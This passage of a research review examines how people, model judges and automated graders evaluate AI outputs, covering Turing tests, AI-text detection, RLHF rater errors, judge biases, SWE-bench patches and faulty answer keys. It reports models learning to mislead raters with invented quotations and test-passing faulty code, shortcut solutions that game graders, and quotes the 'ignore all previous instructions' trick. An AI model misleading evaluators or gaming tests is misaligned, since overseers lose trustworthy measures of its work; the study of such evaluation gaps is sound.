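| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 73% of its five-minute games overall. If interrogators had been unable to tell it from a person, it would have won about half. They must have responded to some real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, like the players who picked the simulated shoal of fish all six times.

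According to Jones and Bergen, interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be rude or sarcastic. Jones and Bergen also suggest that the human witnesses, who had no persona to play, might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had received the same instructions.

The students' accuracy with Llama was closer to chance, but they may still have had a modest ability to spot it. They played only 108 games against Llama with the persona prompt, so their true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 45% to 64%.

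Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, though Turing had imagined questions about arithmetic and chess. They made small talk in 61% and asked about things like opinions, emotions and experiences in 50%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, possibly because models are trained on so much writing about them. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may already have been better at the game.

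Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's style of language (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They were right more often when they noted how the witness handled questions, or that the witness didn't know something any AI should know. The conversations contained more evidence than most interrogators used. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), the best language model picked the human 78% of the time on transcripts from the same experiment, compared with 55% for the original interrogators.

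The 15-minute experiment had 205 new participants from Prolific, who could not end a game early and exchanged a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, so the fall from 76% to 59% may reflect the change of model. Llama is a fairer comparison because it had the same prompt in both experiments. It won 65% of the shorter games and 56% of the longer ones. Extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

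Other tests have varied the length and the language. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against bots. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a three-party test in Finnish completed by 36 participants. All of these tests fall far short of Schwitzgebel's high bar, which requires expert judges and at least an hour of conversation.

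### Readers who write with language models

In Jones and Bergen's games, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at picking the human. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested readers on articles instead of chat and found a large difference between them.

Researchers paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and judge whether a person or an AI had written each one. Every human article had an AI counterpart with the same title and subtitle. The readers worked through batches of 60 articles, half of them by AI, and received no training or feedback. The AI articles in the first batch came from GPT-4o.

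| Readers | AI articles they caught | Human articles they wrongly called AI | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely or never wrote with language models | 57% | 52% | 4.0 |
| Five who often did | 93% | 3% | 4.4 |

The first two columns differed by only about 5 percentage points for inexperienced readers, compared with 89 for experienced readers. The inexperienced readers were still almost as confident as the experienced ones.

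All nine readers saw the same text but interpreted it differently. Inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than machines. Experienced readers knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do. Across all the batches, the experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure, such as a habit of listing exactly three things, in 36%. They also noticed when every expert quoted in an article spoke the same way, or when nothing in it was surprising.

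Russell and colleagues then tried to disguise the AI articles. Paraphrasing them made almost no difference. For a harder test, the researchers paid the five experienced readers to list the clues they looked for and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They then told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would escape detection by anyone using it. The majority vote of the five was still right on all 60 articles in that batch. Across five batches, it was wrong about one of 300 articles.

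Individual readers were less reliable than the majority vote of all five. One reader, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, caught 87% to 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of those o1-pro wrote with the guidebook. Another relied heavily on a mental list of words typical of ChatGPT. When the AI articles were by Claude, that reader caught 80% of them and wrongly called 30% of the human articles AI. The vote remained reliable because the five readers used different cues, so a change in the models' style rarely misled most of them at once.

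These findings may also explain why experience didn't help in Jones and Bergen's games. Frequently chatting with a bot isn't the same as editing its prose, and a message of at most 300 characters has little room for a formulaic conclusion or several quotations that sound alike. The persona prompt also made the models use slang, the same feature that fooled the reader who trusted informality.

Experienced and inexperienced readers are different receivers, much like a practised great tit and one that has never met a wasp. But Russell and colleagues didn't assign anyone to gain experience, so people who edit AI text for a living may have been unusually attentive readers to begin with. Short training has helped little in other experiments. According to the review of earlier work in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), it raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, a much older model, only to about 55%.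 *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that people judging news articles improved over the first 15 to 20 items and got worse after about 30, apparently from fatigue.

Expertise in a subject does not make up for unfamiliarity with how AI models write. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes an experiment in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. In another experiment, spine surgeons could not tell which applicants' personal statements came from an AI.

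Russell and colleagues used AI articles from models that are now about two years old, so their figures don't show how well experienced readers would do today. Of the automatic detectors they tested, only Pangram matched the experienced readers' vote. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text* that the newest general-purpose models now match detectors of that kind.

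### Approval without correctness

Recognising AI text and recognising a wrong answer are different skills, and developers depend heavily on the second. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve of some wrong answers, the original model can learn to produce more of them.

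*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared raters' verdicts on a model's output before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the story but had only three minutes. A story of average length, about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), takes most people about 15 minutes to read. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to read and test it. The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built for the task and once with one based on general preferences.

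| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 30% | 48% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters judged the trained model's output wrongly 58.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. They put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

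In the question task, the trained model backed wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. In the programming task, raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Some of its faulty programs then passed every test raters wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely on those tests.

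In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious flaws in the training. The program had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model, and in about 87% of cases the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

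Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but supplied the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, they did not see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell.

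Chandna and colleagues neither retrained the model with the task-specific reward nor repeated the human ratings, but their work greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead raters, at least for the question task. The flaw was milder for programs, since the training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The criticism affects the evidence about the raters less. People with the story in front of them approved more wrong answers after the training than before it, regardless of how the model came to write its arguments. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

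More recent work finds that persuasive text can mislead people even when the model has had no special training. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged more of a model's answers correct, including wrong ones, when they could read its reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards.

### Length, bold type and confidence

Raters who compare two answers often seem to reward presentation. Compar:IA, a website run by the French government, shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 of these votes on 116 models. It estimated how each feature of an answer related to winning, holding the other features and the models' identities constant.

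An increase of one standard deviation in bold type was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. The figure was 8% for the same increase in length and 17% for the same increase in vocabulary variety. These effects are small in a single vote, since 11% higher odds means winning an otherwise even contest about 53% of the time. But they add up across a whole ranking. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, which formatted heavily, fell 48 places.

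The adjusted ranking may not be more accurate, since a longer answer may be more complete and headings can make an answer easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with other benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side.

Bold type mattered much less in conversations that had gone beyond one exchange, while the effect of vocabulary hardly changed. A reader can see bold type at a glance but has to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, so people may rely less on formatting as they read more. However, visitors choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have cared less about formatting from the start.

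*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compares how much users value style and accuracy. In 73% of choices, a typical user preferred an answer that scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy to one that scored 3, and they almost never picked one that scored 0. But they preferred a perfect answer to one that scored 7 only 57% of the time, and they preferred an answer one standard deviation longer than the alternative 60% of the time. Users noticed bad errors, but moderate errors mattered less to them than length did. Tastes also varied; 46% of users disliked emoji, and 9% preferred shorter answers.

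Raters can favor longer answers even when nobody asks them about length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the survey of what people valued in an answer did not mention length, yet an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more rating points, compared with 3.7 for greater relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for more lists and headings. The preference was weaker in the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, where the chosen answers were only about three words longer on average than the rejected ones.

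There is less evidence that raters reward confidence. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that confident answers may win votes over cautious ones with equally good information, but it does not measure this effect. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, however, cautious wording made almost no difference to ratings (0.05 points), while refusals and disclaimers lowered them by about two points. Raters there seem to have objected more to getting no answer than to getting a hedged one.

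### Missing a flaw or not minding it

A rater who approves an output may have noticed nothing wrong with it, or may have noticed something and not cared, just as a male bowerbird might court a robot whether or not he can tell it from a female. Researchers can ask people separately what they notice and what they prefer. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real users' answers from an online platform. They thought the AI answer looked less human in 93% of comparisons but preferred it in 60%. Someone who saw only the preferences might have concluded that the AI answers had passed for human ones. Asking both questions on the same screen may have affected the replies, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

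Paying raters for correct verdicts can help show whether they missed an error or noticed it and tolerated it. Wen and colleagues paid raters $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one, so raters who approved a wrong answer had probably failed to notice the error. Visitors to Compar:IA lose nothing by voting for the worse answer, and the organisers acknowledge that some may not read both answers carefully. The site could test whether these voters miss errors or tolerate them by offering a random sample of them a reward for finding a mistake in the answer they had just chosen.

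## What do model judges notice and miss?

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers use large language models (LLMs) for much of the rating. A model judge is given a prompt containing the task, the output and instructions for reaching a verdict. The prompt may include a rubric, which lists criteria such as accuracy and clarity and explains how to score each one. The judge then scores a single output or picks the better of two. Researchers can take the verdict from the judge's written reply or from the probabilities it assigned to the possible verdicts, which also show how close the decision was.

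Researchers usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this for 21 models in *Reliability without Validity*. One of their tests was MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts. The models agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, excluding pairs that the experts called ties.

Two judges can also agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

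κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench, κ was only 0.38 to 0.51, and Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates what judges can do. But chance can't explain most of the gap between raw agreement and κ, since 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70 when two verdicts are equally common. The researchers left ties out of the raw figure but apparently kept them in κ, so the two numbers seem to describe different sets of pairs.

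Neither number shows which errors a judge misses. Suppose people marked 140 of 200 answers as sound and 60 as flawed, and two judges assess the same answers.

| People's verdict | Answers | Judge A agrees | Judge B agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 140 | 133 | 133 |
| Flawed: off topic | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Flawed: invented quotation | 20 | 19 | 5 |
| Flawed: arithmetic error | 20 | 5 | 19 |
| Total | 200 | 175 | 175 |

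Both judges agree with people 87.5% of the time, and both have a κ of 0.69. If a new system made an arithmetic error in 30 of every 100 answers and no other mistakes, 70 answers would be correct. Judge A would approve about 89 of the 100, and judge B about 68.

Two model judges can agree with people about equally often but differ widely in how often they pick the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84% and 85% of the time on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, Llama matched the label 66% of the time and Gemini 96%. Ranked by κ, Llama was fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so some models may judge better in normal use.

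Using people as the standard also counts it as a mistake when a judge catches an error that the human rater missed. For example, a judge that caught every error would have looked unreliable if scored against Wen and colleagues' raters.

### The same answers before people and programs

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language and three visual tasks. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges, giving both groups the same kinds of material. In most tests, a judge saw one answer and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. The table shows how often judges recognised each kind of answer.

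| Task | People: human answers, machine answers | Trained classifiers: human answers, machine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 67%, 46% | 72%, 83% |
| Associating one word with another | 58%, 47% | Much better than people |
| Conversation | 66%, 47% | 65%, 67% |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55%, 61% | Worse than people |
| Naming three objects in an image | 53%, 63% | 90%, 72% |
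| Moving the eyes over an image | 63%, 50% | 79%, 80% |

The classifiers were simple programs trained on many labelled answers, while the people had no training, so the researchers ran a second comparison that gave both the same small number of labelled examples (40 for captions). This time people did better than the classifiers on captions and colours, and about equally well on conversations. The classifiers kept their lead on the other three tasks. The classifiers' earlier advantage on captions had come from practice, like the great tits' advantage over mantises.

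The two kinds of judge also disagreed about which machines were most convincing. Blenderbot, an older chatbot, was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. When Blenderbot talked to itself, people called the conversation human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two people. The classifier was given only single sentences, while people saw the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people paid more attention to the conversation's overall sense than to the statistics of its sentences.

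People did better than the full classifier on colours, but a version that saw only the colour names still did better than guessing. Human answers include many rare colour names. This pattern is visible only across many answers, as with the headlines in Hashimoto and colleagues' study.

The researchers also tried ChatGPT as a judge without training it for the tasks. It was nearly ten points less accurate than people on captions, but slightly more accurate on word association and more accurate on all three visual tasks. It did poorly on conversations until the prompt included one labelled example. It then recognised 59% of human speakers and 56% of machines. Changing the prompt can therefore change what the same model can detect.

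### Reading someone else's interrogation

In a displaced Turing test, people read a transcript of someone else's interrogation and decide whether the witness was human. In an inverted test, a model makes that decision. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) ran both tests in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, using 500 transcripts, half of them with human witnesses, from an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen.

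The original interrogators were right about 64.8% of these witnesses. The 109 students who read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time. Students called the best AI witness human in 78% of cases and real people human in 58%. GPT-4 called the same AI witness human in 71% of cases and real people human in 35%. Students may have done worse than the interrogators because they couldn't ask questions, but they also came from a different population.

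GPT-4 could tell the two groups apart but mislabelled which was human, as did the students who watched films of crowds. With every verdict reversed, it would have been right 63.6% of the time, almost as often as the interrogators. GPT-4 and the student readers agreed on 56% of transcripts, compared with about half expected from unrelated verdicts, so they often misjudged different witnesses.

When GPT-4 read 50 transcripts in one session with its earlier verdicts still in view, its accuracy rose to 58%, although nobody told it which verdicts were correct. The highest accuracy, 69%, came from a test that used a much smaller language model to measure how much more probable a witness's words were than slightly altered versions of them. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same transcripts. GPT-4's results are a poor guide to how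 well current models judge, since Hager and colleagues' best model did much better on newer transcripts.

### Does a judge favour its own writing?

Developers often use a model to judge outputs that include its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare news summaries without telling them who had written which. In every pair of models, at least one judge gave its own summaries more wins than they deserved, because the shares that the two judges gave themselves added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4's summaries deserve to beat GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, GPT-3.5's deserve to win only the other 40%.

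GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the versions that were better at it also favoured their own summaries more. Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence that models favour their own text because they recognise it. However, GPT-4 reversed 25% of its preferences when the summaries changed places, and Llama 2 reversed 89%, which makes their verdicts less reliable.

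A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. They used pairs of answers in which only one was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Judges that reasoned at length before their verdicts made this mistake less often.

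Even that 86% may have little to do with authorship. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges chose the substitute nearly as often, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained.

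The effect reversed on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose another model's inferior summary more often than their own inferior summary, by 18 to 23 percentage points. The researchers used GPT-5 to label the inferior summaries, so those labels could be wrong. Some self-preference remained after the control. On factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points.

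The remaining effect may be a preference for familiar wording. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied four families of older open models. No judge saw its own text, but each gave candidates from its own family 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than judges from other families gave the same candidates. Judges also predicted text from their own family better, assigning each token about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for this difference shrank the family effect by 61%, but this correlation can't establish that familiarity caused the effect.

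In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored one another's selections out of 7. Two judges gave almost every selection similar scores. After excluding those two and adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found no overall self-preference. This fits the familiarity explanation, since the selections contained none of the models' own wording.

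When the researchers then added labels, judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher if the prompt called it "your own selection" than if it attributed it to another language model. The difference was the same whether the label was true or false. A judge that is fair to anonymous work can therefore become biased if the prompt names the author.

### Order, length and formatting

Swapping the order of two answers can't change which is better, so a judge that changes its verdict after a swap must be wrong at least once, unless the answers are equally good. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested four judges on summaries of 200 news articles. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the summaries changed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs. They usually favoured the summary next to the article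 in the prompt, which was the first summary if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after.

The summaries were very similar and about equally long, so the judges had little besides order to distinguish them. When the judges could answer "equal" and had to consider each criterion separately, their verdicts depended on order 44% to 65% less often. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found almost no position bias in five judges that compared identical answers, perhaps because those judges could declare a tie.

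Position bias also depends on the material. Norman and colleagues found little of it in Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench, where one position won about 54% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a much stronger effect when the same model judged summaries. Its verdicts depended on the order in 908 pairs. In 794 of those, it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in only one did it choose whichever came first both times.

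Asking a position-biased judge the same question again, with the answers in the same order, mostly produces the same error, whereas swapping the answers reveals it. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability, but it picked the answer in one position in about 69% of its comparisons.

A model judge may be able to detect a flaw even when its choice depends on the order in which it sees the options. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared original research designs with versions containing a planted flaw, and they often chose the original in one order but not the other. When the more capable models chose correctly in only one order, their explanations identified the flaw more than 86% of the time, so few of those correct choices were lucky guesses.

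The evidence on length is mixed. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the summaries' lengths, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Afterwards, when winners were only about one word longer than losers on average, the figure was 57%. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. That doesn't rule out a length bias, because a judge that undervalued long answers could show no correlation if the longer answers were usually better.

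Soumik tested the effect of length more directly by padding answers to nearly three times their original length. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the longer version. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges usually chose it.

Models and people differed more clearly on formatting. Soumik showed judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Two people are too few to show what readers generally prefer. Still, a developer who used one of those four models to compare systems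 could mistake heavier formatting for better answers.

### Inputs that one network can't tell apart

Swapping and padding answers can reveal only the biases that a researcher thought to test. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched directly for differences that a network misses. They recorded how one stage of a network responded to a natural image or sound, then adjusted noise until that stage responded in almost the same way. The result is a model metamer, an input that the network treats as equivalent to the original from that stage onward.

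Metamers from the later stages of a network were often completely unrecognisable to people. The network's responses at that stage barely distinguished a metamer from the original, while a person could tell them apart at once. Changes to the networks' training made the metamers easier for people to recognise but did not remove this difference between networks and people.

Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, and the metamers they recognised best tended to be the ones people recognised best. Each network therefore seems to ignore some differences that people and other networks respond to. These networks classified images and sounds rather than judging essays, so the experiment doesn't show how common such blind spots are in language models. It does suggest that a second model could catch some of the errors the first one misses, but not the errors they share.

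## What do automated graders notice and miss?

An automated grader's blind spots are easier to predict than a neural network's, because someone specified exactly what the grader checks. Unlike a person, it doesn't tire, and it scores identical outputs the same way every time unless its setup is faulty.

| Grader | What reaches it | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | What a program does on the inputs the tests try | Faults on other inputs, or code that nobody else can follow |
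| Answer key | The final answer | Bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer |
| Proof checker | Every step of a proof written in a formal language | A formal statement that differs from the one people meant |

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 issues, mostly bug reports and requests, from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its solution must pass every test, including some that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and others that check that nothing else has broken.

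Real projects also require a maintainer, one of the people who look after the code, to accept the patch. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025). It had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large projects, and the agent passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none could go into the project as it was. Of the four that had passed, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one still didn't do what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one.

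METR's staff were not the projects' maintainers. They also did not report how human-written patches would have done under the same review, so a score of zero out of 15 could just mean that the reviewers were very strict.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) dealt with both problems. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.) Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models wrote for 95 issues. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and were not told which patches were human.

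The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR's figures imply that they accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. METR also showed them AI patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. If the failed patches serve as the control and the human patches as the live animal, the AI patches that passed have an acceptance score of about 0.56.

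On average, the models' success rate was 35 percentage points higher when measured by the tests than when judged by the maintainers. The gap shrank to 24 points when METR divided the maintainers' figures by 0.68, the share of human patches they accepted, to allow for their rejecting some good patches. That share comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would still leave a large gap of about 16 to 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

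Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Poor quality included long-winded code and code that ignored the project's conventions. Tests of a program's behaviour can't detect these problems, but better tests could have caught the other two kinds of failure. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing patches were rejected for poor quality. GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Claude models.

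The comparison was not entirely fair to the AI models. They had one attempt each, whereas human authors usually revise their patches after feedback, and maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer reviewed every patch. All five models are more than a year old, so the gap may be quite different today.

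*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents and found that projects had merged 71% of them. This doesn't contradict METR's result, because people choose which jobs to give an agent and can ask it for changes before accepting its work.

Maintainers miss things too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 accepted patches in which coding agents had tried to fix slow code. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the patch had achieved anything. A maintainer can notice clumsy code by reading a patch but may have to time the code to find out that it is slow.

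### Outputs fitted to the grader

Developers often train models by rewarding outputs that pass a grader, and an agent that can run the tests may keep trying until something passes. Both processes favour whatever the grader approves, including outputs that don't do the job. The same weakness in a grader matters more when proper solutions are rarer. If 1% of attempts at a hard task solve it properly and 4% pass by a shortcut, such as handling only the cases in the tests, an agent that submits its first passing attempt will submit a shortcut four times out of five. On an easier task, where 60% of attempts are proper solutions and 4% are shortcuts, only about 6% of passing attempts are shortcuts.

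Training can make shortcuts more common as well, as it did when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing simple tests.

A model can also pass by already knowing what the tests require. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later release of the software might have added it. The model had apparently learned about the option in training.

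OpenAI then recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80% must have earned at least about 10 of those percentage points on broken tasks. On between 4% and 9% of tasks, depending on who reviewed them, the tests checked too little and an incomplete fix could pass, but these figures don't show how often models passed that way.

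Mistakes in an answer key can reveal this kind of fitting more directly, because a model that is accurate on the subject should not match them. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for reference answers that stronger models were less likely to give, a sign that those answers were wrong. One leading reward model's judgments matched the apparent mistakes 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land thinks the model may have been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it.

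*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) found the opposite pattern on a test of identifying a word's meaning in context. When researchers corrected the answers to 211 questions, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5, whereas a model that had memorised the published answers would have lost points.

### When the answer key is wrong

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each with an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 wrong, but when they consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, which the physicists then corrected.

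The grading also depended on how the researchers asked for the answer. The same formula can be written in many ways, so they supplied values for the quantities in it and compared numbers instead. They later found that two questions left a convention unspecified, and had to change the answer key to accept the different choices.

A grader that compares formulas directly can mark a correct answer wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the answer key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader gave the model no credit.

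Physicists on the team attributed 194 of 308 errors on six physics benchmarks to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the audit. The team had removed 86 of the original 202 questions, which could account for some of the rise.

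Audits like these are better at finding correct answers that the key rejects than wrong answers that it accepts. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Chandra and colleagues likewise describe rechecking answers that had seemed wrong. A model and an expert are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance, but they could both copy a mistaken formula from the same paper. Rechecking a random sample of accepted answers would help find such cases.

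A program can also introduce mistakes into an answer key. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a tax benchmark whose instructions prohibited a certain amount from falling below zero. The program that calculated the reference answers left out that rule, and restoring it changed 27 of the 300 answers. On those questions, a model that followed the instructions correctly would have been marked wrong.

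### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker doesn't need a reference answer. In Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. But someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel can't check whether the translation matches what they meant.

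A mistranslation can make a proof worthless. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) describes an early attempt, in another proof system, to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a famous theorem about prime numbers. The definition of "prime" was so restrictive that no number satisfied it. Any statement about all members of an empty set is true, so the proof was valid but established nothing about primes.

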